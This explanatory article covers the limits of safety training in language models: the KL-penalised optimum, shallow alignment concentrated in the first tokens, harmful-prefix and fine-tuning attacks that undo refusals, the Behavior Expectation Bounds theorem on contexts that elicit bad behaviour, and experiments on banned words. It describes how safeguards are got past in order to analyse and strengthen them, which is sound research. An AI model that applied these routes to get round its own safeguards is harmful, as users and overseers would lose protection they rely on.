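OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality made goblins more common. Developers use the same kind of training to make unwanted content less likely, but the network can usually still produce it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as changing how often a model uses abilities it already has. It cites Yue and colleagues, who found this for reasoning, and infers that safety training likewise makes refusals more likely without removing the ability to write harmful text, which the model gained in pretraining.

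Developers often don't want to remove a model's ability to produce the content. An assistant that couldn't produce a swear word couldn't quote a customer's voicemail that contained it or explain the word to someone learning English. Developers therefore need to know which contexts make the content likely. Some people search for such contexts on purpose, and researchers have shown that they often succeed, but ordinary text can also make the content likely by accident.

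### The optimum of KL-penalised training

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply y to a given context and receives a reward R(y). A penalty keeps it close to the reference model. If π is the new model's distribution over replies in that context and π₀ is the reference model's, training tries to maximise

average of R(y) over replies drawn from π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

β sets the strength of the penalty, and the logarithms in this section are natural. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that developers use this objective both for human preferences and for problems with checkable answers, and that only the source of the reward differs.

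*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation of the best possible π. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

R(y) − β × (log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every reply, this rearranges to

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y) ÷ β + constant

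Taking exponentials gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward ÷ β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R ÷ β) in the place of the evidence.

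Z is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it for a real model, but it cancels when we compare two kinds of reply. Suppose that all undesired replies receive the same reward, and that all other replies receive a reward higher by some gap. Then

odds of undesired content after training = odds under the reference model × exp(−gap ÷ β)

A reply that the reference model could produce keeps some probability as long as the reward gap is finite and β is above zero. Zhao notes that as β shrinks towards zero, the distribution concentrates on the highest-reward replies that the reference model could produce.

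### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the reference probability of some undesired content is 1%, the reward gap is 2 and β is 0.2. The odds of that content fall by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, and its probability falls to about 5 in 10 million.

If related text in the context brings the reference model's probability of producing the content to 50%, the trained model's probability depends heavily on whether the reward gap is still 2 in that context or has shrunk, say to 0.4.

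| Reference probability | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.000045 | about 5 in 10 million |
| 50% | 2 | 0.000045 | about 5 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.14 | about 1 in 700 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.14 | about 12% |

If the gap holds, the related text multiplies the odds by 99, as it did in the reference model. Ideal post-training subtracts a constant from the log-odds, so the model remains as sensitive to related text as before, but the content stays rare because its odds start so low. With the full gap in place, the content would need a probability of 99.995% in the reference model to reach 50% after post-training.

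The shrinking gap multiplies the odds by a further factor of about 3,000. Most of the risk in this example therefore comes from the penalty on the content failing to generalise, and less comes from the related text.

A gap can shrink because the reward acts only during training. After that, the model's weights alone determine its output probabilities in a given context. In a context unlike those used in training, the "gap" is just β times the difference in log-odds between the reference model and the trained one. This formula describes what the network does there, but it can't be used to predict how large the gap will be.

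### Why real training falls short of the optimum

Even in familiar contexts, a developer shouldn't count on undesired replies being as rare as 5 in 10 million, partly because reward models make mistakes. If one undesired reply in a thousand is subtle enough to get full reward, training won't make those replies rarer. They make up 1 in 100,000 of all replies, about 22 times the formula's estimate for all undesired content.

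Another reason is that little reward is left to gain once the content becomes rare. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, at the optimum, the gain in average reward equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the old and new models, one in each direction. For a given β, a smaller gain therefore means a smaller divergence. In the example, the gain can't exceed 0.02, which comes from removing a penalty of 2 from 1% of replies. By the time the content appears in only one reply in 10,000, the model has already achieved 99% of that gain. Training also has few chances to reduce the content further, because it rewards only replies that the model samples, and the model now rarely samples the content.

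A small β should in theory suppress the content further, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network often can't represent the ideal distribution, and that with a small β such a network tends to put nearly all its probability on a few valid replies. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which turns the formula into a loss computed directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) show that losses of this type specify only how the two replies' probabilities should differ, so both probabilities can rise or fall together. If the preferred reply becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one twice as likely, the loss improves even though the undesired text has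 become more common.

### Contexts that safety training did not cover

Some contexts are common in pretraining text but absent from safety training. Suppose a customer pastes forty posts from a forum where people insult their broadband company, and asks the company's assistant to help him write the next one. Pretraining text contains many such threads, but the developer's safety examples may all be short questions that make improper requests. If so, the thread gives swearing a high reference probability in the formula, and no training example has set the reward gap for this context.

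The risk is greatest when pretraining taught the model a lot about what follows text like the prompt, but safety training didn't teach it how to respond. Unfamiliarity alone matters less: if the customer pasted a garbled file that resembled nothing in pretraining, the assistant might respond badly, but the file wouldn't make any particular insult likely.

Safety training does generalise to some extent. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two small chat models on 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers, and Google's Gemma 7B gave them 2.1% of the time. Their base models gave harmful answers 68.6% and 85.4% of the time. The developers probably hadn't trained on all these exact requests, so the models had learned something that carried over to new ones. But the requests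 were all direct, and safety training covers direct requests best. Even zero harmful answers out of 330 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.

The most closely studied gap in safety training data is that almost no examples show a model what to do once its own reply has started to go wrong.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". They then gave the same requests to the base models, which had no safety training, and started the replies with the opening words of a refusal.

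| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B base: harmful replies | Gemma 7B base: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When given the first five words of a refusal, the base models were nearly as safe as the safety-trained ones. People who start a refusal usually finish it, and pretraining text reflects that. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing only the probabilities of its first few tokens.

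To test whether safety training had done this, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the 330 requests, all written by another model. At each token, they computed the KL divergence between the chat model's next-token distribution and the base model's. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were nearly the same as the base model's.

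The chain rule explains how a model can rarely give harmful answers and still be likely to complete one once it has started. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given the opening. Suppose training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.00001 and leaves the second at 0.9. Harmful answers become 50,000 times rarer, and the model will do very well on any standard test. But if a harmful opening does occur, the rest still follows nine times out of ten. Sampling could produce such an opening by picking an unlikely token. A long reply on an innocent subject can also drift into undesired content after several hundred tokens, when it is too late to refuse at the opening.

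The divergence may drop partly because later tokens are usually easier to predict, and two models that are both nearly certain of the next token can't differ much. But predictability can't explain the whole drop, because further training raised the divergence at the later tokens, as described below.

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. In instruction tuning, the model imitates people, and no one naturally writes half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely teaches it to recover from one.

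Qi and colleagues also found that undesired content can come back through ordinary further training. In this part of their study, Llama 2 7B Chat initially gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests. Fine-tuning it on a harmless dataset of summarised conversations raised the rate to 23.4%. Fine-tuning on database queries instead raised it to 15.4%, and school mathematics raised it to 3.3%. When they repeated the training with a loss that strongly discouraged changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens, the three rates fell to 3.2%, 3.2% and 2.0%, and the model learned the new tasks nearly as well. So much of this model's protection depended on a handful of tokens. Gemma hardly changed under the same fine-tuning, with rates between 2.0% and 2.9% compared with 1.8% before, which suggests that the fragility varies a good deal between models.

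### Teaching a model to recover

If safety examples never show a reply switching from harmful content to a refusal, the obvious remedy is to add some that do. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse straight away half the time, and to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the rest of the time. The text in the second case is odd, because the harmful answer breaks off mid-sentence and an apology follows. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers.

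After this training, the divergence from the base model was much higher at later tokens. When a reply already began with harmful text, the original model went on to give a harmful answer 42% to 57% of the time, depending on how much of that text there was, while the retrained model did so 2.8% to 4.5% of the time. In four other stress tests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 37–84% to 1–19%. Answer quality fell only slightly, with judges preferring the retrained model's answers to an older OpenAI model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model.

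The 256 examples produced large but uneven improvements. In one stress test the rate dropped from 84.3% to 1.0%, while in another it fell only by about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The remedy fills one gap in coverage and may help much less with others.

Later work has found other ways to make training affect tokens deeper in a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented DPO examples in planned stages and measured how strongly training had suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with standard DPO. Standard DPO therefore also had some effect well beyond the opening.

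*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it commits to a decision. The trained model then differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment, with the largest difference near the decision and a smaller one afterwards. The reply still depends heavily on the text before it, since overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. The training has moved the critical tokens and given the model more text on which to base them.

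A model may also detect that its output is harmful even as it continues to produce it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. The model's internal vectors at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and did so better as the reply got longer. The vectors at the reply's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. Safety training may therefore have taught the model to recognise harmful content at any point in a reply, but to act on it mostly at the start of a turn.

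*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) uses "shallow" in another sense, to describe a model that refuses without reasoning about what the request would lead to. A model could be shallow in one sense but not the other. For example, it might refuse at any point in a reply, but only in response to familiar alarming words.

### Why training changes the first tokens most

Several later papers argue that gradient descent is part of the cause. When the training target is a token that the model already gives probability p, gradient descent pushes that token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p. The first word of a refusal might have a probability of 0.01 in a base model, so its push is 0.99. If a later word already has a probability of 0.95 because the refusal is well under way, its push is only 0.05.

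*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a base model becomes nearly certain of each next token after the first few, the training signal at later positions is nearly zero, both in instruction tuning and in DPO. Lyu and colleagues checked this condition on two Llama base models, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of text, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5. A token with probability 0.5 still receives half of the maximum training signal, so the condition is met only loosely. Lyu and colleagues argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings mean the same thing. That seems right, since training a model to prefer one wording of a refusal over another does little for safety.

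*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a different proof, about harm instead of predictability. It shows that training signals concentrate on the positions where the text determines whether the reply will be harmful, and vanish after them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens affect the predictions of all later ones, so the weights that handle them receive gradient from many positions.

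The data may also carry little information about later tokens. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate team (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that the difference between a preferred reply and a rejected one is often concentrated near the beginning.

The recovery examples worked with the usual kind of loss and a change only to the text, which suggests that data matter a great deal. This also fits Young's result, because when half the examples turn back after a bad start, the start no longer determines the outcome, and the model can learn something from the later tokens.

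Most of these measurements come from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some released in 2023, so they are weak evidence about how deep safety training goes in the largest commercial systems. The developers of those systems can also train on recovery examples.

### Behavior Expectation Bounds

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain conditions, a developer cannot make undesired content so rare that no context would bring it back. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They define a model's behaviour in a given context as the average score of the next sentence it would produce.

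They then write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of two components:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ is badly behaved and P₊ is well behaved, like the crude forum and the help desk in the earlier two-source example. The number α is the weight of the bad component before any context, and safety training makes it small. The theorem has three conditions:

- The weight α is above zero.
- The average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the context.
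- After any amount of text drawn from P₋, the two components still differ in what they predict next. The average KL divergence from P₋ to P₊ for the next sentence must stay above some number d. (Wolf and colleagues call it β, which here already stands for the strength of the penalty.)

Under these conditions, for any small number ε, there is a context that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. It needs at most this many sentences:

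(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) ÷ d

The odds of the bad component start at about α, and each sentence in the context multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, as in the two-source example. For sentences drawn from P₋, the average logarithm of that ratio is the KL divergence, which is more than d. After n sentences, the log-odds have risen by more than d × n on average, so at least one text of that length must raise them by more than d × n. For the bad component to outweigh the good one, d × n has to exceed roughly log(1/α). The other two terms cover the increase from even odds to near certainty.

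With d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 9 sentences when α is one in a million and 16 when α is one in a trillion. Making the bad component a million times rarer therefore raises the bound by only seven sentences. The ideal KL-penalised training in the worked example, which cut the odds 22,000-fold, would add 10 to log(1/α) and so raise the bound by five sentences.

The same calculation covers other safeguards. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour is evidence for P₊, and the length of bad context needed to overcome it grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's earlier good replies are also evidence for P₊, so a bad context has to outweigh them too. If the developer samples N replies and shows the user only the best-scoring one, the bound grows by log N ÷ d, which is 1.4 sentences for N = 16.

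Nobody can extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for P₋. As both models were given more text in the disagreeable copy's style, the original's predictions approached the copy's, roughly in line with the theory. The fitted values implied that the original model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, close to where it did change. A prompt encouraging good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence. Across the behaviours they studied, log(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and d was between 5 and 20.

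Wolf and colleagues also estimated d for the base model and found it about five times smaller than for the chat model. From this, they conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so each bad sentence is stronger evidence. The two effects would partly cancel.

### How much the theorem shows

The theorem establishes that a suitable context exists, but not that ordinary users will meet one. If their text followed the well-behaved component, P₊, we could limit how often they would. The likelihood ratio P₋ ÷ P₊ averages at most 1 over text drawn from P₊, so the chance of a ratio of k or more is at most 1/k. Bringing the bad component to even odds takes a ratio of about 1/α, so the chance of such text is at most about α.

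Not all text from real users comes from P₊. Someone who pastes an abusive thread, edits a villain's dialogue or asks for a summary of a violent court case may have no bad intent, but the text they supply is much more typical of P₋. The theorem doesn't cover how often this happens, which depends on who uses the product and what for.

The mixture assumption is easy to satisfy, because one can split any distribution into two parts, for example by the source of the training text. The other two conditions are more demanding. The bad component has to stay bad on average after every possible context, even though real arguments can calm down and villains in stories can repent. It also has to stay distinguishable from the good component indefinitely. If d shrinks as the text gets longer, the required length may depend on α in some other way, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. In the equation from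 Bigelow and colleagues given earlier, each further example counts for less than the one before. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling log(1/α) would quadruple the number of examples needed.

Developers can also train a model so that the theorem's conditions no longer hold. Once a model has learned to recover from a bad start, most of the probability after a bad start belongs to texts that recover, so bad text is weaker evidence for the component that stays bad. A developer could also try to reduce α by leaving some content out of pretraining, which a later section covers. The theorem covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't rule out a model producing one bad sentence and then correcting itself.

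### Does post-training change only the weights?

If post-training only lowers α, the model keeps everything it learned about the bad component, and enough evidence will bring that component back at full strength. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea. It derives a formula for how the probability of a behaviour rises with the number of examples of it in the context. One set of constants in the formula gives the prior weight of each behaviour, and another gives the probability of an example under each behaviour, which represents what the model knows about it. Fitting the formula before and after post-training shows which constants changed.

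They first trained small networks on artificial text from five sources, as Xie and colleagues had done, and then post-trained them to favour one source. Small amounts of instruction tuning changed the prior weights a lot but the model's knowledge of the sources much less. Larger networks needed more tuning before the weights changed. With enough tuning, knowledge of the disfavoured sources declined too. DPO affected knowledge of all five sources, including the favoured one, consistent with Yuan and colleagues' point that both probabilities can fall together.

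Arora and colleagues compared the base model of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's instruction-tuned version. The tuned version had lower prior weights for unsafe behaviour and for several unwanted personality traits. But as evidence for a behaviour accumulated in the context, its weight eventually approached the maximum in both versions. They conclude that instruction tuning changes the prior but not the knowledge, perhaps because developers spend much less computation on it than on pretraining.

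The fits don't show whether language models are Bayesian, and Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that they are. Across seven tuned models, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, and three formulas with no Bayesian basis had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. The Bayesian formula did better at predicting long contexts from short ones on the artificial text, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the next best. Arora and colleagues' small networks did lose knowledge of the disfavoured sources under heavier training, so the result for Llama 3.1 8B may depend on how much post-training that model received. A developer who did far more post-training might get a different result.

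## Does telling a model not to say a word make it more likely to say it?

Developers can also forbid a word in the prompt, as OpenAI did when it told Codex not to talk about goblins. But the ban itself puts the word into the context, where it may act as a prime. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987), 34 students said aloud whatever came to mind during two five-minute periods and rang a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. They tried not to think of the bear in one period and tried to think of it in the other. While suppressing the thought, they still reported it more than once a minute. Students who suppressed it first then reported it about 22 times when they tried to think of it, compared with 16 times for students who tried to think of it from the start. *Ironic Effects of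 Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 such studies, comparing people who suppressed a thought with people who concentrated on it. Differences were measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and a positive figure means that the people who suppressed the thought had it more. The average during suppression was −1.38, so suppression mostly worked, but it was +0.34 when people also had a demanding task, such as memorising a number. After suppression ended, the average was +0.19, which no longer differed significantly from zero after a correction for bias from small studies.

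Wegner's explanation has two parts: an effortful search for other things to think about, and an automatic process that keeps checking for the forbidden thought. A demanding task weakens the search but not the check. Nobody has shown that language models contain two such processes. In a model, the forbidden word itself also stays in the context at every step. The studies of people measured how often they had a thought, whereas a developer cares about what the model writes. The studies also compared suppressing a thought with concentrating on it, but a developer wants to know whether banning a word works better than not mentioning it at all. A ban could produce far fewer mentions of goblins than "write about goblins" and still produce more than a prompt that doesn't mention them.

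Of the mechanisms described earlier, induction heads could make the forbidden word more likely, while instruction tuning and copy suppression could make it less likely. We can find out which effect is larger only by measuring.

### One-word answers with and without a ban

The most direct measurement comes from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), in which Shailesh Rana, an independent researcher, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts that each call for a one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". A fifth of them were idioms with the last word missing, and the rest were facts, common-sense questions, short creative prompts and surreal sentences. Rana included a prompt only if a second language model produced the intended answer without being shown it. Rana later corrected errors in the paper's first version and reran every experiment. The results below are from the rerun.

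Each prompt had two versions. Both asked for exactly one English word, and one of them also forbade the intended answer by name. P0 is the baseline probability, the probability that the answer's first word is the target when the prompt contains no ban:

P0 = sum over spellings of P(spelling | prompt) × P(the word ends there | prompt, spelling)

The spellings differ in capital letters and in whether a space comes first. The second factor ensures that "Paris" counts and "Parisian" doesn't. P1 is the same quantity when the prompt contains the ban. Rana calculated both from the model's probabilities. Rana also drew 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in total, to get the violation rate, which is the share of answers that contained the forbidden word.

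| P0 | Prompts | Violation rate with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

The ban made the model less likely to use the forbidden word. The model used it 44% of the time with the ban, but would have used it at least 80% of the time on those prompts without it. The 44% violation rate therefore isn't evidence of backfiring, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why Negative Constraints Backfire*.

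The task also made the ban unusually hard to obey. The forbidden word was the only good answer, and the model had to reply with a single word, so it could obey only by answering badly. A model asked for a paragraph about Paris without the word "Paris" has many good ways to comply. Violation rates in ordinary writing could therefore be much lower, even for words with the same baseline probability.

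P0 predicts averages better than individual cases. A logistic curve in which the violation rate rises from 5% at a P0 of zero to 45% at a P0 of one fits the five group averages well, but it explains little of the variation between single answers (pseudo-R² of 0.165, where 1 is a perfect fit). Two prompts with a P0 of 0.95 can have very different violation rates.

### The net effect of the ban

To study that variation, Rana sorted the prompts into 624 failures, where the model's answer contained the forbidden word, and 1,876 successes, where it didn't. The software generated each answer by picking the most probable token at each step. The ban raised the word's probability (P1 was above P0) in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes.

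That amounts to about 170 prompts where the model said the word and 240 where it avoided it, so the ban raised the word's probability on about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or 16%. The count includes rises of any size, so some may be numerical noise. When Rana ran identical prompts in different batches, the probabilities typically differed by 0.003 and in one case by 0.18.

The size of the change matters more than its sign. For the two outer groups, Rana reports the average change separately for successes and failures:

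| P0 | Outcome | Prompts | Average change in probability with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Success | 465 | −0.90 |
| 0.8 or more | Failure | 438 | −0.19 |
| Below 0.2 | Success | 942 | −0.02 |
| Below 0.2 | Failure | 62 | +0.41 |

Weighting each average by its number of prompts gives the net effect. Where P0 is high, the ban lowers the word's probability by

(465 × 0.90 + 438 × 0.19) ÷ 903 = 0.56

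Where P0 is low, the ban raises it by

(62 × 0.41 − 942 × 0.02) ÷ 1,004 = 0.007

The published averages are rounded, so the second figure could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.012. On average, the ban helped a lot with words the model was likely to say and made almost no difference to words it was unlikely to say.

The average for unlikely words combines tiny decreases on most prompts with large increases on a few. The rise of 0.41 follows largely from how the groups were formed, although Rana argues that it doesn't and takes it as a sign of priming. A word with a baseline probability below 0.2 can hardly become the most probable answer unless its probability goes up, so selecting the failures in this group mostly selects the prompts where the ban backfired. The rises are real, because Rana calculated the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from a few samples. For about 6%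 of the prompts in this group, naming the word brought it into the answer.

The rise may be partly due to the experiment's design. The forbidden word was always the best answer, even on prompts where Qwen probably wouldn't have found it, so banning "oracle" could have suggested it as an answer. Rana didn't include a third version of each prompt, with the word in a neutral sentence and no ban, which would have shown how much of the rise came from the mention alone.

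The high-probability group is just as divided. The ban removed nearly all of the word's probability in successes and little of it in failures. Sorting prompts by outcome guarantees some difference, but not one this large, because a prompt would also count as a success if the forbidden word kept a probability of 0.4 and another word had 0.5.

### The ban's path through the network

Next, Rana looked for where in the network successes and failures differ. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. A method called the logit lens calculates next-token probabilities from the vector at the last position after every layer, not just the final one. This shows roughly what the network would predict if it stopped at that layer.

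Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had almost no probability in any condition. Without the ban, it then rose in the same way for prompts that would later turn out to be successes and failures. With the ban, it rose until about layer 25 in successes and then fell, while in failures it kept rising. For prompts with a P0 of 0.8 or more, the final probability fell from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes and from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures. (These figures are for the word's first token, which other words may share, so the drops are smaller than those in the table.)

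Rana found that in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, the network's last position paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the "Do not" in front of it. This pattern is about as common when a ban works as when it fails, so it can't be what makes a ban fail.

The forbidden word's final logit is the sum of contributions from attention and the feed-forward networks across the layers. In layer 27, for prompts with a high P0 and a ban, the feed-forward network added 9.7 to that logit in successes and 12.4 in failures, while attention subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Most of the difference therefore enters through the feed-forward network, but it may originate elsewhere, because attention has already changed the vector that network works on. The figures also leave out what the layer adds to competing words, which matters just as much.

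To test cause and effect, Rana used activation patching on 250 prompts, half of them failures, with 50 from each range of P0. Rana first ran the network on each prompt without the ban and saved the vector at the last position after every layer. Rana then ran the prompt with the ban, but replaced the vector after one layer with the one saved from the first run. The later layers continued from the saved vector, though they could still get information about the ban from earlier positions through attention. If the forbidden word became more likely, the replaced vector had been lowering its probability. Rana repeated this for each layer.

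| Layer after which the vector is swapped | Change in successes | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
| 18 to 19 | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.01 to 0 |
| 20 to 23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| 24 to 25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 |
| 26 to 27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The result for layer 27 is true by construction because no layer comes after it. The swapped vector produces the prediction without the ban, so the change is the ban's whole effect with the sign reversed. The earlier rows are more informative. In successes, a swap after layer 25 restores less than a fifth of the probability that the ban had removed, presumably because the last two layers attend to the ban again and lower the word's probability a second time. In failures, a swap after layer 24 removes about as much probability as the ban had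 added. This suggests that mentioning the word starts to raise its probability a few layers before the ban starts to lower it, and that the ban fails when the last layers don't lower it enough to offset the earlier rise.

However, the failures in this sample were not typical. Only about a fifth had a P0 of 0.8 or more, compared with 70% of all failures. In failures with a P0 that high, the ban usually lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. The patching results for failures therefore mostly describe the less common kind, in which the ban raised the word's probability. Swapping only one layer's attention output, instead of the whole vector, changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single layer's attention explains the effect.

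### What ReboundBench compares

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for the rebound effect seen in people. Their benchmark, ReboundBench, has 5,000 prompts that each name a topic, forbid a word and then continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. For example, a prompt asks for something about farm animals, forbids "sheep" and then mentions cows and pigs. The extra text, which is on the topic, grammatical filler or a repetition of the surrounding text, stands in for the demanding task in the experiments on people. After this text, they measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

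The paper reports that rebound appears immediately after the ban in nearly all the models, and is strongest with text on the topic and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little or no rebound. The paper concludes that models become more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it.

This conclusion depends on the baseline that "more likely" is measured against. For each model, the baseline is the forbidden word's average log-probability in the longest 5% of prompts, where the most text separates the ban from the point of measurement. "Rebound" is the increase in the word's log-probability over that baseline, in bits. The baseline prompts also contain the ban, but Mann and colleagues reason that a thousand tokens of other text weaken the instruction so much that the word returns to its natural probability.

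But the extra text also changes the word's probability for reasons unrelated to the ban. In an invented example, "sheep" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the farm prompt without a ban, and 1 in 4,000 right after the ban. A thousand tokens later, when the text has moved on to tractor prices, the probability is 1 in 64,000. This measure gives 4 bits of rebound, although the ban cut the word's probability to a quarter. A word is usually more likely to recur soon after a mention than much later, whatever the sentence said about it. Text about cows and pigs also makes "sheep" more likely, which may be why text on the topic produced the strongest "rebound".

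Mann and colleagues describe a better comparison. Their design includes a matching prompt without the ban for every length of extra text, and they define a score that subtracts one log-probability from the other. A developer would need to know whether the ban makes the word more likely than not mentioning it, and a negative score would mean that it does. Mann and colleagues report no values for this score.

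Most of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, are also base models, for which a ban is just another sentence that contains the word. If a ban made the word more likely in those models, that would be weak evidence that it does the same in chat assistants.

Mann and colleagues also switched off each of the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct in turn and measured how the forbidden word's probability changed. Most heads had little effect, while 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to lower the word's probability. The strongest effects came from the middle of the network, with the main suppressing heads around layers 8 to 13 and the main amplifying heads around layers 12 to 17. These effects may not be responses to the ban, because a head that copies any recently mentioned noun would also raise the probability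 of a forbidden one. Repeating the test with the word in an ordinary sentence would show whether the effects depend on the ban.

### Reading a forbidden concept from the hidden states

A ban might keep a word out of the output but leave its meaning active inside the network. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested this with 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and 136 requests, such as describing an arctic environment. Each request came in five versions: unchanged, with an instruction to include the concept, with a ban on the concept, with a ban that described the concept without naming it, and with a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers.

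For every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the network's internal vectors (its hidden states) whether a concept is present. A score near 1 means that the probe detects the concept. The following scores come from the positions of the words associated with the concept:

| Layer | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
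| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The forbidden concept is far easier to detect than an absent one throughout the network. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may have to keep a concept active to avoid it.

A simpler explanation for much of this is that the probe detects the words "white bear" in the prompt. It already scores 0.80 at layer 0, whether the prompt bans the words or requests them. Layer 0 must be the input to the first layer, because the results cover 33 layers and the network has 32. Each vector there is only a code for its token, so the probe can only be recognising the words themselves. The scores in later layers would probably also be high if the network just kept a record of the prompt's words, so they can't show that it represents the concept in order to avoid it. The ban's one effect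 is to lower the scores slightly from about layer 8 onwards.

The researchers included a ban that never names the concept to rule out this explanation, and it raised the score to 0.56 in layer 4. But a description of a large white arctic mammal uses words associated with polar bears. When the researchers repeated this part of the study with Mistral 7B, this ban had its largest effect at layer 0, before the network had combined the words into a description. Related words alone can therefore produce a large part of the effect.

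In one comparison, the ban made the concept clearly easier to detect than the request did. When the probe used only the prompt's last token, the layer 3 score was 0.67 with the ban and 0.37 with the request. However, the example ban ends with "white bear", while the example request puts those words earlier and ends with "in the description". The last token is therefore closer to the concept's name in the ban, which could explain the difference in such an early layer. Ending both prompts with the same words would make the test fairer.

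Ramnauth and Scassellati found that, overall, requested concepts were more active than forbidden ones. The full white-bear effect would require the reverse, so they don't claim to have found it.

### Leakage into the output

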